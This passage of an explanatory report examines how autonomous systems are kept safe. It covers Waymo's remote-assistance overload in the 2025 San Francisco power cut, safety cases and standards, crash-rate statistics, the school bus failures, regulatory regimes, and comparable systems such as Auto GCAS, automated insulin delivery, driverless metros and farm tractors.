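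Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights in part of a city, and 500 vehicles there each send a request every 3 minutes. About 167 requests arrive each minute, and the queue grows by 27 a minute even if no requests come from elsewhere. After ten minutes, 267 requests are waiting and a new one waits almost two minutes. After half an hour, the wait is nearly six minutes.

Averages do not show this. If the power cut lasted six hours and happened once a year, it would add about 60,000 requests to an annual total of some 26 million, or 0.2%. The company's average number of requests and its ratio of agents to vehicles would look the same as in a year without a power cut. Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day and uses forecasts of trips and mileage to plan its staffing. Such forecasts work well for regular peaks such as Friday evenings, but they cannot predict an event that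 makes hundreds of vehicles send the same request at once.

The queue keeps growing only while new vehicles enter the area to replace those that have stopped. If the dispatcher closes the area, the queue levels off, because a waiting vehicle sends no further requests. With 420 vehicles moving, 140 requests arrive each minute, which is the most the agents can clear. Any vehicles beyond 420 must be standing still. The table gives averages, on the assumption that each vehicle stops until it has its answer.

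| Vehicles in the area | Time per request | Moving | Stopped | Wait for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 s | 420 | 80 | 4 s |
| 800 | 30 s | 420 | 380 | 2.2 min |
| 500 | 60 s | 210 | 290 | 3.1 min |
| 800 | 60 s | 210 | 590 | 7.4 min |

Once the remote agents are fully occupied, each extra vehicle sent into the area adds one more stationary vehicle. Harder questions have an even larger effect, because doubling the time per request halves the number of vehicles that can keep moving. Closing the area early therefore helps more than hiring a few more agents. Zoox told Markey that it tracks its remote staff's workload in real time and, when necessary, will add staff, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

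### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation of the electricity company PG&E tested Waymo's remote supervision when it cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service, told the vehicles to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves.

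Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that the vehicles had handled the early stages of the outage, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By evening the requests were overloading the agents, and some vehicles remained stopped at junctions. Waymo had also relied on PG&E's estimates of when power would return, which proved too optimistic, and had let trips in progress continue so riders could reach their destinations.

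Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages, each lasting at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo said only about 800 had entered the affected area, so many must have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three vehicles directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

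The vehicles had a safe enough rule for dark signals and used it thousands of times. The requests for confirmation were an extra precaution from Waymo's early deployment, when the fleet was small and an agent was nearly always available. With hundreds of vehicles in the same power cut, the precaution became a hazard. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That reasonably describes the decision to keep the service running, but the software also allowed vehicles to wait at junctions when agents could not answer soon.

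In its reply to Markey, Waymo says that its vehicles look for a place to pull over if they lose a stable connection. An overloaded team of agents is a different fault, because the connection works but the vehicle gets no answer. A tripwire on waiting time would cover both faults. For example, a vehicle that has had no answer after 20 seconds could fall back on the four-way-stop rule if the junction is clear, or pull over if it is not.

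Smith, a law scholar, writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a vehicle is arguably at Level 3 if it simply pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not. He wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition that a Level 4 vehicle must reach by itself.

Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In such a jam, agents waste time if they answer requests in the order they arrive, because a vehicle at the back cannot move even after it gets its answer. They should first free the vehicle at the front, which requires software that treats the fleet as a whole. Smith suspects that much of the industry manages its queues poorly, and that this can make delays longer than a shortage of staff alone would.

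The people who should have coordinated the response were also overloaded. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo attributed the delays to the same surge in requests.

Waymo has since given its vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively, and has introduced a way to rank operational problems by urgency. That should reduce the number of requests, which helps more than answering them a little faster. But at the March hearing, its representatives would not say when the company would have enough capacity to ensure faster responses.

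Extra agents would probably not have prevented the next mass stranding. Dozens of Waymo vehicles got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Two weeks later, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during emergencies and major events, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports.

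## Judging whether the evidence of safety is enough

San Francisco's mayor asked for tougher standards after robotaxis had already blocked traffic in the city. To judge a system before such problems occur, a regulator can examine a written argument for why it should be safe and its record on the road so far. The record is more convincing, but it takes time to accumulate and provides little evidence about rare events.

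### From a claim to an indicator

A safety case begins with a claim about the whole system, such as "the shuttle is acceptably safe when it carries passengers in the town centre". Its makers divide this claim into smaller ones until each can be tested. The resulting argument uses all four methods. The claim that the shuttle drives well inside its ODD depends on the objective specification, while the claim that it copes with leaving the ODD depends on monitors, a fallback and sometimes a remote assistant who answers in time.

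*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) works through the domain-exit part for a driverless lorry that must not drive in heavy snow. Applied to the shuttle and its rain limit, the argument looks like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Indicator that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the ODD creates no unreasonable risk | The three claims below | Crashes and near misses outside the ODD |
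| The shuttle measures rainfall correctly | Tests of the sensor against a weather station | Share of heavy showers on the weather radar that the sensor missed |
| It recognises a reading above the limit as an exit | Software tests on recorded data | Logged readings above the limit with no exit declared |
| It then reaches a minimal risk condition | Track tests of the pull-over | Share of pull-overs that did not end in a safe stop |

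Loba and colleagues added the last claim to the template they started from, to show how such an argument can be extended. Without that claim, a shuttle that detected every downpour but kept driving would have satisfied the argument.

The right-hand column lists safety performance indicators, which the makers track after release. Each needs a threshold. Suppose the makers claim that the shuttle detects at least 95% of its rain exits, and it has 40 exits a year. They should then expect about two misses a year. If the claim were true, five or more misses would occur in fewer than 5% of years, so five is a reasonable threshold for rejecting it. A fleet of 50 shuttles would collect 40 exits in about a week, but a cloudburst that catches 30 shuttles should not count as 30 separate tests. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the makers may find that they set the threshold badly. They may also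 have to change the sensor or shrink the ODD.

Safety cases can go wrong when people write them last, around whatever evidence they already have. Loba and colleagues give the example of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

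### What three standards ask for

ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and grade each one by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it matters, and whether a person could still prevent the harm. Together the grades give a level from A to D, the strictest. Sudden loss of braking at speed would be a D, for which the standard's target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. A car's driver can sometimes prevent the harm by steering, which lowers the level. The shuttle has no driver, so more of its hazards are rated at or near D.

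Nothing had broken in Uber's test car in Tempe, but its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, where a system works as designed but its design or sensors are not good enough. It also covers foreseeable misuse. Makers must find the situations that expose such weaknesses, reduce the risk from the ones they know, and look for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable, and they must keep looking after release.

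UL 4600, whose main author was Koopman, requires a safety case covering the whole autonomous product. It contains long lists of topics that the case must address, and also requires performance indicators and an independent assessment. It prescribes no particular road test and sets no pass mark, so a company could follow it carefully and still set its safety target too low. None of the three standards specifies an acceptable number of crashes per mile.

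### How many miles without a death?

Suppose fatal events happen independently, at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record that long would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers in America. The human rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if its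 rate equalled the human one.

A single death raises the 275 million to 435 million, and a second raises it to 578 million.

The calculation also treats all miles as alike. Suppose heavy rain makes up 5% of a fleet's driving. To get the same assurance about heavy rain, the fleet needs 275 million miles in it, or 5.5 billion miles in total. At 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in early 2026, that would take about 26 years. A developer can shorten this by sending test vehicles out whenever it rains. But it can't predict where a child will run out from between parked cars, so it has to rely on simulation and staged tests for such events.

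### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. This record doesn't pass their test, because people have died in crashes involving Waymo vehicles. Waymo therefore bases its comparison with human drivers on outcomes that are more common than deaths. The table covers all of these miles.

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
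|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts and are slightly too narrow because the calculation assumes the human figures are exact.

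The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the districts where its vehicles drive most, and for injuries it adds an estimate of unreported crashes. The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The figures for front-to-rear crashes are 169 and 88.

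An outside check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and counts only incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which excludes most of them. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with cyclists the ratio was 1.19, but it rests on three crashes, and the interval, from 0.38 to 3.69, is too wide to show whether Waymo's rate is higher or lower than that of human drivers.

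The two studies estimate similar reductions in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, but use different human benchmarks. Waymo's is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS's is 1.49. Waymo raised the human figure to account for unreported crashes and riskier districts, while Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from Waymo's count and used averages for whole urban areas. The two approaches give nearly the same result overall, but not in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark of 6.71 gives a 90% reduction and IIHS's benchmark of 1.27 gives 76%. The studies also cover different years, but the San Francisco results are still stronger evidence that there is a reduction than of its size.

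The crash rates in both studies count every crash, whoever was at fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that the robotaxi was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 Waymo crashes. Comparing insurance claims with those for human drivers takes fault into account, because other people claim against a vehicle they blame. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than for human drivers. Against drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

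### What the critics dispute

Zipper (2026) collected the main objections for Bloomberg in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. The Argument soon published a reply, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. Its writer disclosed a family tie to Google, which shares a parent company with Waymo.

The sharpest disagreement was over deaths. In its first 127 million miles, Waymo was involved in two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another car. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divided the miles by two and got a worse rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. The Argument objected that this compares Waymo's involvement in fatal crashes with the national death rate.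 When two cars collide and one person dies, both cars have been in a fatal crash, but the national rate counts one death against the miles driven by both. Human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 56 million miles, while Waymo was involved in one per 63.5 million.

The Argument is right about the units, but two fatal crashes are too few to support a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo runs from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it has driven too few to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

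Waymo drives mostly on slow city streets, but this weakens the comparison less than it seems to, because both studies also exclude freeways from the human figures. The favourable numbers therefore provide no evidence about freeways, where Waymo's vehicles drove into closed construction zones in 2026. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison.

About half of the robotaxis in Teoh and colleagues' sample were empty when they crashed, so they had no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated how much this matters, using crashes from all American operators. Among fairly serious crashes, someone was hurt in 66% of those involving human drivers and in 28% of those involving driverless vehicles. Counting only occupied driverless vehicles raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether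 or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, because the absence of passengers makes crashes less harmful but can't explain why there are fewer of them.

Koopman also told Zipper that developers should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, because miles driven with old software are weak evidence about the new version. Waymo pools data from its releases because, it says, smaller samples are less conclusive, and it relies on its safety case to approve each release. For common crashes, it could also assess each major release separately. Over two months at 4 million miles a week, human drivers would have about 130 injury crashes and Waymo, at its usual rate, would have 23, so a dangerous release would show up quickly. Human drivers would cause less than half a death on average over the same distance, so two months of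 data after a reset would be too little to draw a conclusion about deaths.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. The average for all drivers includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A Hunter College report compared Waymo with New York's ride-hail drivers and concluded that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was 1.5 times theirs. Professional drivers are a fair and more demanding comparison, but according to the newsletter Changing Lanes, a single incident makes up a third of the statistical evidence. With about three incidents in all, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4.

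Zipper also warns that total deaths might not fall, because robotaxis are pleasant enough to increase traffic. At the reported injury rate, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replace before injuries rose. The gain would disappear with much less added driving if the passengers would otherwise have taken a bus.

### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a collision near an elementary school in Santa Monica. At about 8:30 a.m., a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road in front of it. An empty Waymo vehicle travelling at 17 mph in the opposite direction braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

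Waymo uses a modelled driver called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict") to estimate whether a person would have done better in a particular crash, which crash rates cannot show. This driver is sober, always watches the hazard, and takes a realistic time to respond. Engineers reconstruct the scene, put the modelled driver in the vehicle's place at the same speed, and calculate when the driver would brake and how fast the vehicle would be going at impact.

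A small difference in when a driver brakes can greatly change the severity of a collision. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give the speed at impact, so the figures here are illustrative. If a driver travelling at 17 mph starts braking at 8 m/s² when 3 metres from the girl, the car hits her at about 7 mph. If the driver starts braking about a quarter of a second later, when 1 metre away, it hits her at about 14 mph, with more than four times the energy.

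The model starts both drivers at 17 mph, so it leaves out the choice of speed. The limit was 25 mph, but the crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, next to a line of cars outside a school. In the illustrative case, the first driver would have stopped short of the girl from any speed below

√(17² − 7²) = 15.5 mph

A careful local driver might well have been going that slowly. Comparing a vehicle with the modelled driver can therefore show whether the vehicle reacted quickly once the girl appeared, but not whether it should have expected her. The model is also Waymo's own. NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January, and in March the NTSB was still determining the probable cause.

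### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo's robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses while their crash statistics stayed excellent. None of the violations behind the December 2025 recall had led to a collision, so they did not affect those statistics.

Even crashes of this kind would barely have moved the average. Suppose situations with school buses account for 0.1% of the injury risk in human driving. A robotaxi is ten times as dangerous as a person there, and 82% safer everywhere else. Its overall risk compared with a person's is

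0.999 × 0.18 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.19

and its advantage falls from 82% to 81%. Someone who looked only at the average would never notice.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's vehicles broke the school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do. Waymo maintains that its vehicles did better than human drivers from the start. Settling this would require knowing how many stopped school buses each group encounters.

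Robotaxi failures also recur differently from human ones. Austin's school buses carry enforcement cameras, and only about 2% of the human drivers they catch offend again. The vehicles in a robotaxi fleet share the same driving software, so they all repeat a mistake until engineers find a fix that works. Koopman's point about the odometer also applies, because a new software release introduced the fault.

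A system that prevents four injury crashes in five is worth having even if it handles one kind of situation badly, but Waymo could have restricted its service without shutting it down. Austin's school district asked the company to stop operating during the hours when school buses were picking up and dropping off children, and it refused. A domain limit of a few hours a day would have kept most of the benefit. Koopman proposes that states introduce something like the penalty points on a human driver's licence, so that repeated violations automatically lead to such a limit.

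### Who approves a system and its limits

| | Who approves the system | What the applicant must show | Who limits where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | Nobody in advance; makers certify their own vehicles | That the vehicle meets equipment standards | Mainly the maker |
| California | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | That it can drive safely within a stated ODD | DMV, through the permit |
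| UK | Transport secretary | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers | Transport secretary, in the authorisation |
| EU | A national type-approval authority | A safety case, backed by audits and tests | Member states and local authorities |
| China | The industry ministry, with other ministries | Results of tests and supervised pilots | Ministries and city governments |

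American federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but none tests how well software drives. NHTSA acts once vehicles are in use, through investigations and recalls. Companies must report crashes to it, but IIHS points out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that they need not report miles driven. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, and IIHS wants mileage reporting to become compulsory. States decide whether driverless cars may use public roads, and their rules differ widely. Texas required no permit until a 2025 law introduced a state authorisation, which rests largely on the company's own statements.

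California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. It can suspend these permits or restrict them, for example by keeping vehicles off freeways. A robotaxi company also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. For years, California's best-known safety figures were counts of disengagements, when a test vehicle's automation switched off or a safety driver took over. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that disengagement reports cannot establish which operator is safer, and notes that the state has since adopted rules requiring wider safety reporting. California police previously could not issue a ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law, because there was no driver to cite, but since July 2026 they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance.

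The UK wrote the comparison with a "careful and competent" driver into its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. This standard is stricter than the average driver in Waymo's statistics and closer to NIEON. The government plans to bring the full system into operation in the second half of 2027. It also created a permit scheme for pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services, and had aimed to open it in spring 2026. A robotaxi service also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

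EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires a safety case for the type approval of fully automated vehicles. As first adopted, it covered only small series, which for cars means up to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. Type approval alone doesn't entitle a vehicle to drive in any particular area. In Germany, for example, a federal office approves the vehicle and a state authority approves its operating area.

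The UN rules adopted in June 2026 are meant to spread a similar approach. UN regulations usually take effect about seven months after adoption, so these would take effect in early 2027. The EU, the UK and Japan belong to an agreement to recognise other members' approvals. The United States and China do not, though both belong to a parallel agreement that sets technical rules but leaves certification to each country.

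China has written narrow operating domains into its approvals of automated cars. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 cars, one for traffic jams at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other for speeds up to 80 km/h in Beijing, each on designated roads. Cities set most of the rules for robotaxis, and Shenzhen, Beijing and Wuhan have their own regulations.

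The American and European systems differ most clearly in how they regulate software updates. Waymo needed no federal approval for the August 2025 software release that led to the school bus recall. Under UN Regulation 156, which applies in the EU, a manufacturer must assess whether an update affects anything the authority approved and, if it does, go back to the authority before releasing it.

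## The same methods in aircraft, medicine, rail and farming

No regulator can test a robotaxi in every situation that might arise on a city street. Engineers have used the same four methods on machines that operate in simpler surroundings, and several of these machines have worked well for years.

| | Fighter jet's ground-collision system | Automated insulin delivery | Driverless metro | Autonomous tractor |
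|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Do no harm, do not interfere, then avoid the ground | Keep blood glucose near a target | Run to time within safe speeds and distances | Work the whole field without hitting anyone |
| Domain | Mapped terrain, working navigation, not landing | One wearer's settings, a working sensor and pump | Closed track | Fields with stated slopes, soil, crop and weather |
| Tripwire | The predicted escape path comes too close to the ground | Predicted low glucose, or missing sensor data | The train nears the last point at which it can brake safely | An obstacle, or the edge of the field |
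| Fallback | Roll level and pull up | Stop insulin, or return to a preset rate | Brake to a stop | Stop the tractor and its implement |
| Supervisor | Pilot | Wearer | Control room | Farmer, often at a distance |

### A last-second pull-up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out from a hard turn or lost track of which way is up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives the same share of deaths but puts the share of F-16 losses at about half.

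A warning does not help an unconscious pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on American F-16s in late 2014, therefore takes over the controls. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* sets out the steps for an open-source version intended for small aircraft:

1. Predict the path the aircraft would follow if it began its escape manoeuvre now, given its speed, bank, weight and the wind.
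2. Around each point on that path, draw a circle as wide as the uncertainty in position, and look up the highest ground inside it on a stored terrain map.
3. Add a buffer of a couple of hundred feet for errors in the position, the prediction and the map, and for computing time.
4. If the path dips below that height, check for faults and for a normal landing. Either one blocks the manoeuvre.
5. Otherwise, fly the escape and then return control to the pilot.

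An F-16 has one escape manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull of 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. Suppose it is diving at 30° and 450 knots (232 m/s), so that it loses 116 metres of height a second. In a pull of *n* g from a dive angle γ, the height lost before the jet is level is roughly

*v*²(1 − cos γ) / (9.81 × (*n* − 1))

which comes to 184 metres. If the roll takes one second and the buffer is 60 metres, the manoeuvre has to begin 360 metres above the ground, 3.1 seconds before impact. Starting half a second late would use up nearly the whole buffer.

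This is close to the Simplex architecture, with the pilot in place of the complex controller. The pilot may do anything as long as the simple pull-up could still recover the jet.

### Why avoiding the ground comes last

According to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, the designers of Auto GCAS required it first to do no harm, second not to impede the mission, and only third to avoid collisions, which is its purpose. If its data on the aircraft's attitude is unreliable, the system does nothing, because a pull in the wrong direction could cause a crash.

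The second rank is more surprising, because the shuttle's makers counted one missed domain exit as equal to 1,000 needless alarms when they set their thresholds. But a pilot, unlike the shuttle, can switch the monitor off. Suppose pilots always leave on a system that prevents 98% of these crashes, the figure Auto GCAS was designed to approach. A more cautious version would prevent 99.5% if left on, but if its needless pull-ups lead a tenth of pilots to turn it off, it prevents only about 90%.

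Researchers tested what pilots would tolerate by having them fly towards terrain and pull up at their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The nuisance budget is the time between the point where an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance and the point where a full-strength recovery only just clears the ground. Earlier designs used height instead of time, which works badly because an aircraft 100 metres up is less than a second from the ground in the dive above and five seconds from it in a 5° descent at the same speed.

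Aviation Today (2018) reported that tests put the last moment when an alert pilot could still prevent a crash at 1.5 seconds. If that is the time available, it corresponds to 174 metres of height in the example, and the 60-metre buffer takes up about a third of that. A less accurate map would require a larger buffer, which could make the system intrusive. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) turns this idea into a formal test that requires at least one control to reach its maximum during the escape. If a gentler manoeuvre would have been enough, the system acted too early.

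Pilots can also override a recovery in progress. Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as the jet approaches the trigger point, so the pull-up seldom comes as a surprise. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms was the main reason they trusted the system. The researchers also warn that pilots who trust the system too much could fly more aggressively and use the arrows to judge how low they can go. Interviews with test pilots cannot show whether pilots in ordinary squadrons do this.

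### Twelve saves and one jet without the system

By 2018, Auto GCAS had saved eight pilots and seven F-16s. Lockheed Martin now credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated that count in December 2026 when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Popular Science describes two of the rescues, both of pilots who passed out over Nevada in 2020. In one, the system engaged at about 2,600 feet.

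The number of saves is small and the figures come mostly from the maker, but each save is stronger evidence than a crash-free mile on the road. When the system pulls a jet with an unconscious pilot out of a dive, the jet would almost certainly have crashed otherwise, so nobody has to estimate how an average human would have done.

There is less evidence about needless pull-ups. Edwards Air Force Base says that engineers had been adjusting the path predictions, recoveries and buffers since 2010, partly to reduce needless pull-ups. For small civilian aircraft, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports "low nuisance operations" in 53 test flights totalling 61.3 hours. Even if there had been no needless activations, so short a record would not rule out an average of one every 20 hours.

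FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* states that the F-16 has not had a single ground collision since the system, Auto GCAS, was installed. That can be true only of jets that have it, because an F-16 without it crashed in a Michigan forest on the night of 8 December 2020, killing its pilot, who had become disoriented. According to the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021), when the jet was at 7,500 feet and 550 knots with its nose 45° down, an immediate 7 g pull would have levelled it within about 2,000 feet of height. The pilot pulled an estimated 4 g at most, which needs almost twice the height, and the dive steepened.

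The jet had a ground warning system, but it relied on a radar altimeter mounted on the belly. In a steep bank or dive, when the pilot needed the warning, the belly no longer faced the ground, so the altimeter was outside its working range and the pilot would not have been alerted.

A stored terrain map works in any attitude, but using it requires the aircraft's position. The Michigan jet was not receiving satellite positions, and the pilot had been trying to realign its inertial navigation in flight. If the jet had been fitted with Auto GCAS, the system might well have switched itself off under the rule of doing no harm.

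### Insulin that cannot be taken back

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the body over years and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids, within hours. Too much can make a person pass out. An automated delivery system connects an insulin pump to a sensor under the skin that sends a glucose reading every five minutes. In most systems the wearer still has to enter meals.

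Tandem's Control-IQ, one of the most widely used algorithms, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and responds in steps. These are its standard settings, in milligrams per decilitre:

| Predicted glucose | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stop the background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduce it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keep the preset rate |
| 160 to 180 | Increase it |
| Above 180 | Increase it, and give an extra dose at most once an hour |

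The extra dose is deliberately too small because the pump cannot remove insulin once it has delivered it, and a dose goes on acting for several hours. If the predicted glucose is 240 and one unit of insulin lowers the wearer's glucose by 50, reaching 110 would take 2.6 units. The pump gives 60% of that, about 1.6 units, after allowing for earlier insulin that is still working.

Stopping the pump is therefore a slow remedy. If the wearer's background rate is one unit an hour, stopping the pump for half an hour withholds half a unit, which eventually leaves glucose 25 points higher than it would have been. Glucose falling by 2 points a minute drops 60 points in that time. The alarm matters as much as the automatic response because it prompts the wearer to eat sugar, which works faster than anything the pump can do.

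If sensor readings stop for about 20 minutes, the insulin pump returns to the rate that the wearer and a doctor chose beforehand. People used fixed rates for decades before automation, so the risks of this fallback are well known. It is less safe just after a large dose or during hard exercise.

Sue Brown and colleagues tested Control-IQ in a six-month trial of 168 people, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. The comparison group had sensors and pumps without the automation. Users of the automated system increased the time their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. The adjusted difference of 11 percentage points equals about 2.6 hours a day. Neither group had a severe episode of low glucose. One person using automation developed ketoacidosis after the tubing that delivers the insulin failed, which a glucose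 sensor can reveal only after glucose has risen.

Recalls and safety warnings have also revealed faults outside the dosing algorithm. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that repeatedly crashed and restarted, draining the pump's battery until the pump shut down. The US Food and Drug Administration counted 224 injuries. In November 2025 Abbott warned that about three million glucose sensors in the United States might read too low, and linked the fault to 736 serious incidents and possibly seven deaths worldwide. Many people use these sensors without an automated pump, but for those who have one, a false low reading makes the pump withhold insulin while the wearer eats sugar, and both raise glucose. A finger-prick test would catch the error, as lidar can catch a misaligned camera, but wearers will only take one if they have a reason to doubt the sensor.

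### Changing the place to suit the train

Metro engineers can remove hazards from the surroundings instead of designing trains to recognise them, an option carmakers seldom have. Paris fitted platform doors at all 25 Line 1 stations before converting the line to driverless operation, which it completed in 2012. The doors make it hard for passengers to reach the track, so the trains do not have to distinguish a passenger from a shadow there. Stations on Vancouver's SkyTrain lack such doors, so sensors beside the platform stop the trains when something falls onto the track.

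The remaining task is mostly to control speed and distance. Signalling equipment sends each train a limit on how far it may go, and an onboard computer applies the brakes if the train could otherwise overrun that point. Many modern systems calculate the gap between trains as if the train ahead were standing still. At 80 km/h, with guaranteed braking of 1 m/s² and a two-second delay, the gap must be 291 metres. The same assumption was impractical for cars on a motorway because other drivers would fill the gap, which nobody can do in a tunnel.

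Stopping is a good fallback for a train on a closed track, but a train that is on fire should normally carry on to the next station, where passengers can get out. The control room can override the usual response, and staff can reach a stranded train on foot.

A closed track does not protect against faults in the train itself. On 1 June 2019, a driverless train on Yokohama's Seaside Line set off backwards from its terminus and hit the buffers about 25 metres away, injuring at least 14 people. Because of a broken wire, the signal to change direction never reached the motor controller, which was designed to keep the previous direction if it received no signal. Designing it to stop the train instead would have prevented the crash.

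### A field that changes as the machine works

Farmers cannot control the weather or keep a crop at one height. Their machines, however, usually work at no more than 20 km/h and can stop quickly, according to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*. Stopping from that speed takes about 8 metres, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 3 m/s². But a towed sprayer can be more than 48 metres wide, so the part that reaches a person first may be 24 metres from the tractor.

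The work also changes the domain. A harvester may enter a crop 70 cm high and leave stubble of 20 cm, so during a pass it has tall crop on one side and stubble on the other. A crouching child could be hidden in the crop but plainly visible in the stubble. The framework therefore adds a category for the process, with attributes that have a starting value, a trigger and an end value. Here the height changes from 70 to 20 cm when the cutter bar passes. The description should also include the machine's own dust, which can obscure the cameras' view on a clear day.

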